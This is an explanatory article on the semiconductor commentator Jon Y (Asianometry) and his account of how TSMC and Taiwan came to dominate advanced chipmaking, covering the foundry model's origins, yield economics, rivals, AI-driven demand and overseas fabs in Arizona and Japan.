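# Jon Y (Asianometry) on TSMC, Taiwan and the concentration of advanced chipmaking

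## Asianometry, Morris Chang and the foundry model

Asianometry is a YouTube channel and newsletter about the history and business of technology, especially semiconductors. Its creator, Jon Y, lives in Taiwan and has repeatedly covered TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. TSMC makes chips that other companies design, including Apple's phone processors and the Nvidia chips that train and run AI models. Most of the world's most advanced computing chips come from its factories. Most of those factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, so a war or blockade there could cut off the supply for everyone. Nobody planned this arrangement. TSMC opened in 1987 with other people's technology and hardly any customers.

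Jon Y told Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, that Asianometry started as travel videos and moved on to business and history when he ran out of places to film. The interview, *An Interview with Jon Yu About YouTube and Making Semiconductors*, appeared in January 2025, when Thompson added Asianometry to his subscription bundle. Stratechery reported that the channel then had more than 768,000 YouTube subscribers, 31 videos about TSMC and a 30-video course on semiconductors. The videos stayed free, and paying subscribers got transcripts and podcast versions.

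He works mostly from written sources. He described his routine in *Jon Y (Asianometry) on Problems And Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an August 2023 episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. He browses library shelves, reads old textbooks because he finds them better written, and went through about 30 papers for a single video on superconductors. He scripts every word. He also learns from people at companies such as Intel and ASML, though he rarely names them. His own career was in marketing and advertising, he said in *10 Questions with Jon Y at Asianometry*, an undated Asian Century Stocks interview that seems to be from mid-2024. He is therefore a well-read historian of the industry, not an engineer, and his claims deserve most trust where they can be checked against documents. He told Hear This Idea that he was no political analyst and that he tries not to predict relations between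 China and Taiwan because it is "an easy way to look really stupid."

Asked about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could learn any intellectual task a person can do, Jon Y answered that he spent no time on it and did not know what the term meant. He said TSMC's staff did not think about it either: "what they care about is getting the chip done this year." He is a useful source on the hardware that advanced AI would need, but not on whether such AI is near or dangerous. His view in 2023 was that the chip industry wants money, and that if the money is there, TSMC, Samsung and Intel will find ways to keep improving chips for another 10 to 20 years.

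### How a chip is made

A chip is a piece of silicon that can carry billions of tiny switches called transistors. Manufacturers melt silicon, dip a seed crystal into the melt and draw out a long cylindrical crystal. They slice this crystal into wafers, thin discs that each have room for many chips. A fab is the factory that turns wafers into chips.

Jon Y described the fab's work to Thompson as a cycle. In the first step, deposition, a machine lays down a thin layer of material, such as an oxide that protects the transistors. The fab then coats the wafer with photoresist, a liquid that reacts to light. In lithography, a machine shines the pattern of the design onto that coating. Etching cuts the pattern into the layer underneath, while the hardened resist shields the parts that should stay. The fab then deposits another layer and repeats the cycle many times. Finally, packaging puts the finished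 chip into a component that a phone or server maker can use.

Lithography gets most of the public attention, partly because only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines for EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns. Jon Y compares lithography to the printing press because it produces a hundred chips in one pass. But he thinks people overrate the machines. He told Asian Century Stocks that they are like ovens in a kitchen, and that the recipe and the line cooks set one fab apart from another. A fab's skill is measured by its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A wafer costs about the same to process however many of its chips work, so yield strongly affects which companies make money.

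A node is a generation of the manufacturing process, such as TSMC's N3 or N2. The number referred to a distance on the chip until the industry redesigned the transistor by turning it on its side. Jon Y now calls the number a marketing term. The newest nodes in volume production are called the leading edge, and older ones are called the trailing edge.

TSMC's business is making logic chips, which compute, rather than memory chips, which store data. AI accelerators are chips built or adapted for AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. They do enormous amounts of very simple arithmetic, so the harder problem is getting the model's numbers out of memory fast enough. In 2023 Jon Y called this the main bottleneck for AI hardware. These chips therefore need advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory closely in one unit.

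### From RCA to UMC

Jon Y begins his history of Taiwan's chip industry with three setbacks, according to TwinMind's *The Birth of Taiwan’s Semiconductor Industry*, a machine summary of his video of that name. Taiwan lost its United Nations seat to Beijing in 1971 and its diplomatic ties with Japan in 1972, and in 1973 the oil crisis hit an economy that relied on plastics and heavy industry. Electronics was already the island's second-largest export industry, but most of the work was cheap assembly by hand.

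In 1973 the economics minister, Sun Yun-suan, merged three state laboratories into the Industrial Technology Research Institute, or ITRI, to bring in foreign technology and pass it on to local firms. It had 400 employees, ten of them with doctorates, according to a history of the institute in the magazine Asterisk. A year later Pan Wen-yuan, a Chinese-American engineer who had directed a laboratory at the electronics company RCA, drew up a plan to license RCA's chip technology. ITRI signed the agreement on 5 March 1976 and sent 19 engineers to RCA that April, according to Taiwan Today, with more to follow. Robert Tsao, a trainee who later led the chipmaker UMC, put the number at about 30 in the Computer History Museum's *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2011). He spent two months learning production planning and took the complete set of rules home.

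The process Taiwan bought from RCA was old, with features 7 to 7.5 microns wide (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre) when the best American fabs were at 2 or 3. ITRI cared more that the transfer was complete, and the training leader told the engineers to write down everything, even the brand of toilet paper if need be. Sources differ on the price. The summary of Jon Y's video gives a fee of $3 million, bargained down from $7.5 million, while according to Asterisk, Sun agreed to spend $10 million. These are most likely different sums, since South China Morning Post's *Taiwan became top chip manufacturer with US help. Can it stay there?* gives $10 million as Pan's estimate for the whole four-year effort.

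ITRI then built a demonstration fab in 1977, copied from RCA's. RCA had guaranteed a yield of 17%. According to Jon Y, the fab started at 70% and reached 81% by December. Asterisk also gives 70%, and says RCA's own factories reached 50%. Jon Y credits newer equipment and workers with more education than the job required. These yields were the first hard evidence that Taiwan could be unusually good at making chips, as opposed to inventing or selling them.

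No private company wanted to run a fab, so in 1980 ITRI spun off its own company, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC). UMC sold its own simple chips for telephones, calculators and greeting cards that played "Happy Birthday". Accounts differ on how well it did. Asterisk calls it Taiwan's most profitable company by 1985. A second machine summary of a Jon Y video, TwinMind's *How Philips Helped Get TSMC Off the Ground*, describes its success as tepid and gives that as the reason the government tried again.

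### Chang's "least evil" choice

It asked Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments. He recounted his career in an August 2007 *Oral History Interview* for SEMI, the chip industry's trade association. He joined Texas Instruments in 1958 and took charge of a production line whose yield was practically zero. He kept changing the recipe, guided by the physics he had taught himself, and after three months the yield jumped to between 25 and 30%. He rose to run the company's semiconductor business, then moved to its struggling consumer division, and then to a staff job where he felt sidelined. He left, spent an unhappy year or so at General Instrument, and in 1985 accepted an offer from Taiwan's premier to lead ITRI.

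Within weeks, K. T. Li, a senior minister, wanted a business plan for a new chip company in a matter of days. Chang worked by elimination. Taiwan had little strength in research, circuit design, sales or intellectual property. Its one possible strength was manufacturing wafers. A company that did only that would need no designs of its own, could manage with a simpler sales force, and would avoid most patent fights, which at the time were about circuits. Chang called it "the least evil choice." The result was a pure-play foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs and sells none of its own.

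Each part of the foundry model had a precedent. Carver Mead, an American researcher, had already argued that chip design could be separated from manufacturing. Chang had also done foundry work in the 1950s, though not under that name, when Texas Instruments made transistors to IBM's design. He said so in the Computer History Museum's *An Evening with Morris Chang* (2007), a public conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

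Chang's remarks that evening are also the best source on who funded TSMC. He gave the total as $220 million, with 48% from the government, 27% from the Dutch electronics company Philips, and about 25% from a dozen Taiwanese investors. His percentages closely match those in *TSMC 30 Years Ago Today* (McLellan, 2018), which quotes a January 1988 speech by Jim Dykes, TSMC's first chief executive, and gives the split at that time as 48% government and 28% Philips, with private investors holding the rest. The totals vary more. Caixin Global's *How Morris Chang Built TSMC Into a Chipmaking Colossus* (2026) reports that the company registered with $145 million, and McLellan gives an authorised capital of $193 million. The smaller figures probably describe the capital recorded at a given date, while Chang's describes everything the investors committed. SemiWiki's figure for Philips, $58 million for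 27.5%, implies a total of about $211 million, which is close to Chang's.

Philips was the only large company willing to invest, after Intel and Texas Instruments both declined. Philips also provided a 1.5-micron process and the protection of its patents, which TSMC needed before it could sell abroad. These may have mattered more than the money. Chang estimated that ITRI's own process was by then two and a half generations behind the leaders. With Philips's help, TSMC started about two generations behind.

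### How the pure-play model works

Before TSMC, a chip designer without a fab could rent spare capacity from a company that had one. But that company usually sold chips too, so the designer was handing its plans to a possible rival and could expect to lose its place when the rival got busy. TSMC promised never to compete with its customers. "We can have no designs or products of our own," Dykes told investors in 1988. When TSMC polled customers, the most common answer was that they wanted a foundry to be a partner, not a competitor.

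The other attraction was cost. TSMC's second fab, which was about to break ground when Dykes spoke, had a price of $220 million. A start-up that could sell only a twentieth of such a fab's output would have to raise the whole sum to make its own chips, then leave most of the building idle. As a foundry customer, it pays for its twentieth, plus a margin, through the price of its wafers. The foundry also learns from every customer's wafers. Jon Y considers customers TSMC's greatest asset because they pay it to get better at making their products.

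Sharing capacity among customers also helps when demand is uncertain. Some competing foundries let customers buy 15 or 20% of a fab in return for the same share of its output. Chang thought this was a bad deal for both sides and gave Nvidia as an example. It had $27 million in revenue in 1997 and was growing about fivefold in a year, so a fixed share would have been too small within months. Other customers shrank, and TSMC could move capacity between customers because it kept it all in one pool. Chang also judged his fab managers by how many complaints he got from customers. The head of a much bigger company, who hinted over dinner that he might enter the foundry business, told Chang that he judged his own by yield, cycle time and other factory statistics.

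The plan depended on customers, and in 1987 there were few. Established chipmakers sent work out only when a product was losing money or when they were short of capacity, and in the second case they took it back once they had room. At Texas Instruments and General Instrument, Chang had watched designers who wanted to start their own firms give up because they could not raise the money for a fab. He hoped that if a foundry removed that cost, such designers would leave to start companies and become its customers. The number of these "fabless" companies, which design chips and pay a foundry to make them, grew rapidly from about 1991. Chang described the years before that as "touch and go," and TSMC lost money in 1987 and again in 1990.

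This history explains Jon Y's answer when Asian Century Stocks asked whether Intel or Samsung might regain the market share they had lost to TSMC. "They never had it in the first place," he replied, adding that TSMC created the market and then held it for decades. That seems right for dedicated foundry work but is too strong for contract chipmaking in general. Chang recalled that Intel sold spare capacity and that the earliest fabless firms took their orders to Japanese manufacturers, whose technology they trusted more. If any companies lost this business to TSMC, they were probably Japanese.

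### How much was Chang and how much was the state

Asterisk treats TSMC as a natural continuation of ITRI's habit of spinning off companies, and several facts support this view. ITRI supplied the staff and the training. The state was the largest investor and, according to SemiWiki, sought more money from the island's wealthy families. Chang gave the politicians "all the credit" for the RCA licence. Taiwan's broader base of skills also mattered. In ChinaTalk's *How Taiwan Sees the Chip War*, the journalist Lin Hong-wen points to Taiwan's personal computer makers, who needed chips and trained engineers. The historian Honghong Tinn makes a similar case for factories, universities and hobbyists in the Computer History Museum's *Taiwan Rising*.

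But the foundry model is hard to credit mainly to ITRI. UMC came from the same laboratory, with the same licensed technology and a seven-year head start, and it sold its own chips. It began turning itself into a foundry only in 1995, according to the Computer History Museum's introduction to its *Tsao, Robert H. C. (Shin-Chen) oral history*. Chang estimated that ITRI's technology fell another generation and a half behind between 1975 and 1987, because there was no real business to push it forward. The state could fund and staff a chip company, but Chang decided what kind of company it would be, drawing on his three decades in American firms.

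Chang has an interest in how this story is told, and he was speaking 20 years later. SEMI's biography also simplifies the history a little by making him chief executive from the founding, which leaves out Dykes. Jon Y's version makes the bet look slightly less risky than Chang's does. Engineers returning from America had already set up design houses in the science park at Hsinchu, where ITRI and UMC were, and were sending their chips to Japan because they could find no foundry at home. Chang agrees that his first fabless customers were Taiwanese, though "pretty small." So he could see a few buyers, but nobody could foresee the hundreds that came later, and he said he only hoped for them.

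By 1997 TSMC had about $1 billion in yearly sales and a New York listing that valued it at about $6 billion, but it was not yet competing with Intel. Jon Y told Thompson that foundries made their money on trailing-edge chips, and TSMC became very good at making them, with processes designed around the needs of outside customers. In his view, the two companies did not start competing until 2007 or 2008.

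## Why the most advanced chips came to be made in Taiwan

Around 2011 the most advanced logic chips came from Intel, an American company that made them for itself. Jon Y told Stratechery that Intel was then arguably two generations ahead of TSMC, so Taiwan's lead is not much more than a decade old. He attributes this lead partly to the rising cost of each new node and to what chipmakers learn from every wafer they process. Those factors explain why few companies still make the most advanced chips, but they would have helped a leader in Oregon or South Korea just as much. To explain why the leader was Taiwanese, he points to engineers, a helpful government and problems at Intel and Samsung.

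### Who pays for a new node

After TSMC launched the foundry business, investors across Asia funded imitators. Speaking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2024, Jon Y listed several, including Silterra in Malaysia, Chartered in Singapore and a number in Japan. Later, as new nodes became more expensive, a foundry needed revenue from more and more customers to pay for the next one.

A simplified example shows why this favours a single maker. Suppose a foundry must spend $20 billion on a node before its first sale, and customers will pay a total of $30 billion for wafers beyond the cost of running the fab. A single foundry would make $10 billion, but two that split the customers evenly would lose $5 billion each. If one gives up, its customers move to the other, along with the money that would have paid for its next node.

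Following this logic, Jon Y said that N2 is economically "a monstrosity that doesn't make sense" and should not exist without the concentrated spending of about five companies, which he did not name. He then explained that he meant N2 as an example, and that at some point the next node will not pay for itself at all.

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis and appeared on the same episode, gave evidence for this. New nodes used to arrive every two years, but N5 and N3 each took three. When N3 was ready, Apple moved only about half of its iPhones to it. The gains from a new node had also shrunk. By his estimate, going from N5 to N3 made logic circuits about 30% denser and cut the power each transistor used by about 20%, while the memory cells stayed the same size.

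Wafer prices have risen. TSMC charges more than $30,000 for an N2 wafer, roughly twice the price of an N5 wafer, according to a Taiwanese press report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike*. In mid-2024 Jon Y told Asian Century Stocks that TSMC would invest $30 billion that year. The company plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026, according to 张 (2026), whose *台积电法说会* reported on its October call with investors. Very few companies could match that spending, and any that tried would need customers to fill the new fabs.

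### Hundreds of steps and the value of volume

Jon Y told Stratechery he had heard that N3 takes 700 or 800 steps and that N2 takes about 20% more. Each step has to succeed almost every time. If failures are independent and each of 800 steps succeeds 99.9% of the time, about 45% of chips survive. At 99.99%, about 92% do.

That difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point per step halves the cost of a chip. If a $30,000 wafer has room for 60 large chips, the lower yield gives 27 good chips at about $1,100 each, and the higher yield gives 55 at about $545 each. Adding 20% more steps, as N2 does, would cut the weaker fab's yield to about 38% but leave the better fab's at about 91%.

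Jon Y got this calculation wrong on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, where he said that 1,000 steps that each succeed 98 or 99% of the time would still give a 40% yield. At 99%, only about four chips in every 100,000 would be good. A 40% yield needs each step to succeed about 99.9% of the time. His error understates his point, because a fab has far less room for error than he suggested.

Faults are also harder to trace than the formula implies. Jon Y told Stratechery that, as he understands it, they mostly come from newly added steps, or from steps that work alone but interfere with each other. Sometimes a wafer fails its final test and nobody knows where it went wrong. Engineers then change one thing, such as the pressure in one machine, and see whether the result improves. TSMC keeps the steps that work, adds a few and drops those that fail, so each node builds on the ones before it.

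Jon Y says volume is everything in semiconductors. A fab that processes more wafers encounters rare faults sooner and can run more experiments. TSMC shipped about 4.3 million wafers in the second quarter of 2026, according to *台积电2026年Q2营收402亿美元超预期，毛利率67.7%但AI叙事难满意* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. That total includes a lot of trailing-edge work, from which engineers learn little about N2, TSMC's 2-nanometer process. The more useful volume comes from the first big customer on a new node. Jon Y told Hear This Idea in 2023 that TSMC tailored its newest process to Apple, spent about a year fixing problems, and then offered a more general version to other customers.

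Volume cannot be the whole explanation, though. Intel made enormous numbers of PC processors in 2011 and still lost its lead.

### Know-how, suppliers and the state

Some of the knowledge needed to run a fab is not written down. An engineer may spend a whole career studying how one acid behaves at different temperatures. Jon Y told Dwarkesh Patel that he had talked with someone in the industry about how America lost its skill in etching. The person said that masters teach the craft to apprentices, and the apprentices stopped coming. They went to Taiwan instead, where specialists at places such as National Tsing Hua University in Hsinchu still train people this way. This account is one person's recollection and includes no figures, but it fits an industry that publishes little of its best work.

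TSMC also gets a lot out of its suppliers by making them compete. When one company's deposition machine works, TSMC goes to a competitor, gives it a specification and a price, and promises to buy if the competitor's machine passes. Jon Y told Stratechery that TSMC does this with almost every supplier. The two exceptions are ASML and the American company Applied Materials, which people inside TSMC call "Shuang A", or "double A". He did not know what made Applied Materials irreplaceable, and he had just used it as an example of a supplier that TSMC forces to compete.

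TSMC does not always have the stronger bargaining position with its suppliers. The Japanese company JSR develops a photoresist for each new node and raises its prices once TSMC has built the process around it.

These tactics help explain TSMC's costs, but they explain less about why the most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, because most of the suppliers Jon Y names are American, Japanese or Dutch and also sell to TSMC's competitors. Samsung used EUV lithography before TSMC did, as he pointed out to Asian Century Stocks, but TSMC still overtook it. That supports his view that recipes and staff matter more than machines.

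The government's role is more clearly specific to Taiwan. Jon Y told Hear This Idea that TSMC already pays little tax, so it asks officials for power, water and cleared land instead of tax breaks. These are harder to get in America, and he thinks getting them is why TSMC can build so fast. By his 2023 estimate, TSMC used 7–8% of Taiwan's energy, and a single EUV machine drew as much power as three Walmart supercenters. TSMC now plans another 13 plants on the island for advanced chips and packaging over the next few years, according to 张. That suggests Taiwan can still find the land, though finding electricity will get harder with each plant.

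### How TSMC passed Intel and Samsung

Phones gave TSMC a reason to start making the most advanced chips. They needed fast chips that used little power, and Intel missed that market. Morris Chang returned as chief executive in June 2009, during the financial crisis. Ben Thompson, interviewing Jon Y for Stratechery, said TSMC's managers wanted to cut investment, but Chang increased it because he had seen the iPhone. Jon Y agreed that Chang saw the opportunity, but had heard that Chang doubted the iPhone itself would sell. Apple placed its first order with TSMC in 2014, for the A8 chip.

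Intel, meanwhile, was developing its 14- and 10-nanometre processes in parallel in 2012 and 2013, and wanted a very large jump in density from each. EUV machines were still far from ready because their light source was too weak. Intel failed at 10 nanometres, which Dylan Patel blames on its use of cobalt. Jon Y is less sure, because Intel has never clearly explained what happened. He says only that the whole specification was too ambitious.

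Intel's structure then made the delay worse. Its product teams had already designed processors for a 10-nanometre process that the fabs could not deliver, and Jon Y says redoing those designs took two years. A foundry's customers can also design chips for a process that arrives late, but TSMC limited that risk by improving its processes in smaller steps.

Samsung came closer to stopping TSMC. Jon Y tells this story in a video script, written in November 2021 or later, that the Taiwanese magazine Business Next published. Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC researcher, lost out on a top research post and left in February 2009. He officially joined Samsung in July 2011, with a team of 10 to 20 TSMC engineers. Samsung had been working on a 20-nanometre process, but Liang had it go straight from 28 to 14 nanometres and adopt the FinFET, a transistor turned on its side, at the same time. In 2015 Samsung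 brought out its 14-nanometre process before TSMC's equivalent, and won Qualcomm's high-end phone chips and a share of Apple's A9.

The records support the main events. CDRinfo reported that Chang admitted at an investors' conference in January 2015 that TSMC would lose to Samsung in FinFET chips that year. TSMC had sued Liang in 2011, lost the first trial and won on appeal, and Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld that result on 24 August 2015. The ruling barred him from working for Samsung until the end of the year and from disclosing TSMC's trade secrets or information about its research staff, according to *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), a summary by the law firm TIPLO. The court, relying on outside experts who compared the two companies' processes, found that Liang had revealed secrets to Samsung, according to 9to5Mac's *Trade secrets stolen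 from TSMC helped Samsung win Apple’s A9 chip business*, which cites the trade paper DigiTimes.

The script goes further than these records in two places. It says Liang pushed Samsung ahead almost single-handedly, although Jon Y adds later that teams, not individuals, ship chips. It also suggests the ruling probably slowed Samsung down, which seems doubtful because the ban had only four months to run and Samsung was already making the chips in question.

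TSMC's own research effort is a better explanation for its recovery. Jon Y told Dwarkesh Patel that Chang set up a "Nightingale Army", a night shift of researchers who continued the day shift's work, and that they finished TSMC's FinFET after a year or two. The newsletter Arpu describes a "Nighthawk Project" led by Lo Wei-jen, probably the same programme, and credits it with helping TSMC overtake Intel. In Jon Y's script, the research drive was aimed at the later 10-, 7- and 5-nanometre nodes. This fits the dates better than his podcast version, since TSMC was already making its share of the A9 with FinFETs in 2015. Apple gave the next chip, the A10, to TSMC alone.

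Lo later joined Intel, and TSMC alleges a high probability that he leaked trade secrets. Intel describes his hiring as healthy movement of talent. *Taiwan Invokes National Security Law to Protect TSMC Trade Secrets*, a December 2025 report in The New York Times, describes Taiwan's response. Whatever the courts decide, TSMC and the Taiwanese state both act as if an employee can take the know-how with him when he leaves. This supports Jon Y's view more strongly than the story about apprentices does.

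### From Apple's money to AI's

In August 2023 Jon Y thought TSMC's next node depended on Apple. Apple and Huawei had once been the lead customers for TSMC's new nodes, but Huawei was no longer a customer, and people in the industry worried that Apple might decide its chips were good enough. He told Hear This Idea that he would be surprised if an AI company became the exclusive launch customer for N3, N2 or a later node.

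He also said that high-performance computing brought in about 7% of TSMC's revenue, against about 20% from Apple. The 7% is wrong for that category, which includes ordinary PC and server processors and made up 44% of revenue in TSMC's report for the second quarter of 2023. But TSMC told investors that July that AI processors for servers made up about 6%, so he had probably mislabelled a roughly correct figure. The 6% still supports his conclusion that AI was a minor business for TSMC and could grow several times over before TSMC ran out of other work to displace.

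It grew faster than he expected. By the second quarter of 2026, high-performance computing made up 66% of revenue and phones about 20%, according to 虎嗅网. The figures below show how revenue from each node changed. The second-quarter figures come from TSMC (2026), and the third-quarter figures come from 黃 (2026), *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*, an earnings report on the Taiwanese site Newtalk.

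| Share of TSMC's wafer revenue | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| N2 | 3% | 8% |
| N3 | 30% | 33% |
| N5 | 33% | 28% |
| N7 | 11% | 10% |
| Older nodes | 23% | 21% |

虎嗅网 reports that AMD's MI450, an AI accelerator, was among the products behind the first N2 revenue. Most other large customers' AI chips had moved to N3, where TSMC's lines were full. Phone makers use N2 as well: MediaTek launched a flagship phone chip on it in September, according to Insider Monkey's *TSMC’s 2nm Era Is Accelerating With MediaTek*. Jon Y's signal has therefore come only partly true, since an AI chip was among the first products on a new node but no AI company had exclusive use of it. His test may have been too narrow, because AI companies can pay for the leading edge by filling N3, regardless of who uses N2 first.

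According to supply-chain sources cited in Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026), Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity, and Amazon's chip unit was getting more N3. These customers look much like the handful of big spenders Jon Y described in 2024, and together they have made N2 worth building. He told Stratechery in January 2025 that TSMC had arguably expected little from N2 and planned a smaller fab, until AI demand forced it to change plans quickly. The new node initially lowers TSMC's profitability, but larger N2 shipments reduced its gross margin only from 67.7% to 66.4% in the third quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

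The economics do not fail at the next node either. More customers are working with TSMC on A14, due in volume production in 2028, than were working with it on N2 at the same stage. The chief executive, C. C. Wei, reportedly expects A14 to be the bigger node.

The money for new nodes now depends on AI as heavily as it once depended on the iPhone, and AI companies may not keep paying. In mid-2024 Jon Y told Asian Century Stocks that the boom could not last unless ordinary people took up AI widely, because "you can't build roads forever" and eventually somebody has to drive on them. Two years later the spending had not stopped, and TSMC's revenue in dollars was 41% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before.

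### How much of the leading edge is in Taiwan

Figures for Taiwan's share vary because they measure different things. The best known, 92%, comes from a 2021 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, and Boston Consulting Group. It measured factory capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres in 2019 and put the other 8% in South Korea. In 2024 the same two organisations put Taiwan's share at 69% for 2022. Capacity figures include all of Samsung's Korean lines, even if Samsung cannot fill them or get good yields from them.

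TSMC held 72.5% of the pure-play foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That share is for TSMC rather than Taiwan as a whole. It includes old nodes as well as new ones, and excludes the processors that Intel makes for itself. 虎嗅网 puts TSMC's share of foundry capacity for AI chips at more than 90%.

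TSMC currently makes all of its wafers on the newest nodes, N3 and N2, in Taiwan, and they brought in 41% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Its first N3 fab outside Taiwan, in Arizona, is due to start production in the third quarter of 2027. For now, Taiwan's share of the world's leading-edge foundry output is therefore the same as TSMC's. That share is probably well above 72.5%, since TSMC's competitors are relatively stronger in older nodes.

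### Samsung, Intel and Rapidus in 2026

TSMC's lead is recent, which is one reason not to assume it is permanent. Intel led in 2011 and Samsung in 2015, and both have processes that they place in the same class as TSMC's N2. In December 2025, the New York Times described TSMC as "several generations ahead" of Intel, Samsung, China's SMIC and the Japanese start-up Rapidus, which overstates its lead over Intel and Samsung if generations are counted by node name. However, 虎嗅网 judges both companies to be clearly behind TSMC in transistor density and yield, and unlikely to threaten it soon.

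Samsung has a better record as a foundry than Intel, having won Apple and Qualcomm orders away from TSMC. Its memory business can also pay for new nodes while it looks for customers. Intel has the harder change to make. In January 2025, Jon Y told Stratechery that Intel's 18A process looked good "on a conceptual level" but that Intel did not know how to run a foundry. He quoted Morris Chang's remark that TSMC had learned to dance with 400 partners while Intel had only danced alone.

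He also thought TSMC was weak in one respect, and said people inside the company knew it. It improves in small steps and lacks Intel's appetite for radical ideas. TSMC intends to adopt High-NA EUV, ASML's newer machine for printing finer patterns, in 2030, later than some competitors, which will test whether this gradual approach is a weakness. Wei told analysts that the technology will by then be mature and cheap enough for mass production, 张 reports. Intel's experience at 10 nanometres supports Wei's caution, but Samsung's early move to the FinFET shows that a foundry that waits can lose its best customers for a year or more.

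Rapidus is the least likely of the three to soon change where the most advanced chips are made. It aims to produce 2-nanometre chips in 2027, but Jon Y pointed out on the podcast Hear This Idea in 2023 that its rivals would by then have been making them for a year or two. A chip designer has to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a design for a new process, and has little reason to choose a process that is already behind. Jon Y told Stratechery that he had no doubt Japan could make ten perfect wafers of 2-nanometre chips, but was not sure it could make 10,000.

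All three might benefit because TSMC cannot meet demand. Chen reported that N3, N2 and advanced packaging were all still in short supply in September 2026. A customer that cannot get enough wafers in Taiwan has a reason to accept a lower yield elsewhere, and its orders would give a competitor the volume needed to improve. TSMC is adding another N3 fab in Tainan, but it will not reach volume production until the first half of 2028.

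## How far the fabs in Arizona and Japan reduce dependence on Taiwan

TSMC is building advanced fabs abroad partly because foreign governments asked for them. The largest site is in Phoenix, Arizona. Another, in Kumamoto in southern Japan, is due to make leading-edge chips from 2028. Jon Y was at first sceptical about the American project, more for political reasons than engineering ones, but he has since become more positive.

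### What Washington paid

At the end of a video about TSMC in Japan, Jon Y calculated how much the US government would have to give TSMC to match Japan's support of about 40%. The same share of the $40 billion that TSMC then planned to spend in Arizona would be $16 billion. He was not sure the government would want to give a foreign company that much in an election year, though he noted that some of it could come as tax credits.

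In his April 2024 newsletter, *TSMC's CHIPS Act Money*, Jon Y repeats this passage and then admits, "I should not have been so skeptical." The US government had just announced $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. TSMC in turn added a third fab and raised its planned investment to $65 billion.

The grant is only about 10% of the $65 billion plan, but at the time the United States also gave chipmakers a tax credit worth 25% of what they invested in fabs and equipment. If the whole $65 billion had qualified, the credit would have been about $16.3 billion, bringing the total with the grant to about $22.9 billion, or 35% of the plan. The loans add less than their face value because TSMC has to repay them. Washington therefore came close to Japan's 40%, mostly through the tax credit, which Jon Y called underrated.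 A July 2025 law raised the credit to 35% for fabs and equipment that come into use after 2025.

TSMC raised its American commitment to $165 billion in 2025 and to $265 billion in July 2026. The $6.6 billion grant is 2.5% of that total. It may have helped get the first fabs started, but it is too small to explain why TSMC keeps adding more. In an October 2025 video from Phoenix, Jon Y called the American boom real, and the expansion since then supports him. Part of that expansion is still only a plan, though. When analysts asked for a timetable for the latest $100 billion, the chief executive, C. C. Wei, said he had a plan but no firm schedule, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

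### Why Kumamoto was quicker

TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020 and had to postpone it. It announced its Kumamoto fab in 2021 and opened it on schedule in early 2024, as TaiwanPlus' *Why Was TSMC Fab Construction in Japan So Smooth?* points out. The Taipei Times (2024) attributed the American delays to clashes with labour unions and slow subsidies.

Japan's money came sooner than America's. Mochizuki (2024) reported that on the day the Kumamoto fab opened, the economy minister promised another ¥732 billion ($4.86 billion) to expand the site. The newsletter Interconnected put Japan's total at about $8 billion, more than the American grant. According to another Interconnected article, builders in Kumamoto also worked around the clock and had strong local support.

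TSMC's partners in Japan had a stake in the fab. Sony is the fab's main customer, and the car-parts maker Denso bought a share. Suppliers were also close by. Jon Y told Stratechery he had heard that nearly all of TSMC's materials, as opposed to its machines, come from Japanese companies. *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025), says that in Arizona TSMC brought in construction firms from Taiwan to work alongside American ones, and that getting permits took about twice as long as in Taiwan.

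But Kumamoto was the easier project. Its first fab was designed for nodes from 40 down to 12 nanometres, according to Culpium's *TSMC's Latest Japan Announcement Shows its Increasing Savvy*. TSMC had years of practice with these nodes, which do not need EUV lithography. Arizona started with N4, an improved version of N5, and both need EUV. Kumamoto's speed is therefore weak evidence that Japan could build a leading-edge fab faster than America, and its second fab will be a better test. TSMC's fab in Dresden also uses older nodes, from 28 to 12 nanometres, and Germany is paying about $5 billion of its estimated $11 billion cost, according to Jon Y's newsletter *TSMC's New Fab in Germany* (2023).

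### Was Chang right about the cost?

In 2022 Morris Chang predicted that America's attempt to bring chipmaking home would be "a very expensive exercise in futility." He said that tens of billions of dollars in subsidies would not be enough and that American chips would cost too much to compete on world markets.

Chang had tried it before, in 1996, when TSMC set up WaferTech, a fab in Washington state, with three of its customers. He had expected costs to be comparable to Taiwan's and later called that "extremely naive." Patel and colleagues report that the fab took four years to get running normally, and that even then its profit margin on identical products was 20–25% lower than in Taiwan.

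Estimates of Arizona's costs vary widely, partly because some cover building a fab and others cover processing a wafer. TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025) finds that processing a wafer in Arizona is less than 10% more expensive than in Taiwan. American labour costs about 200% more, but labour is less than 2% of the total. Equipment accounts for well over two-thirds, which keeps costs at the two sites close. TechInsights treats Chang's figure of 150% as a rule of thumb for building the first fab at a new site with an inexperienced workforce.

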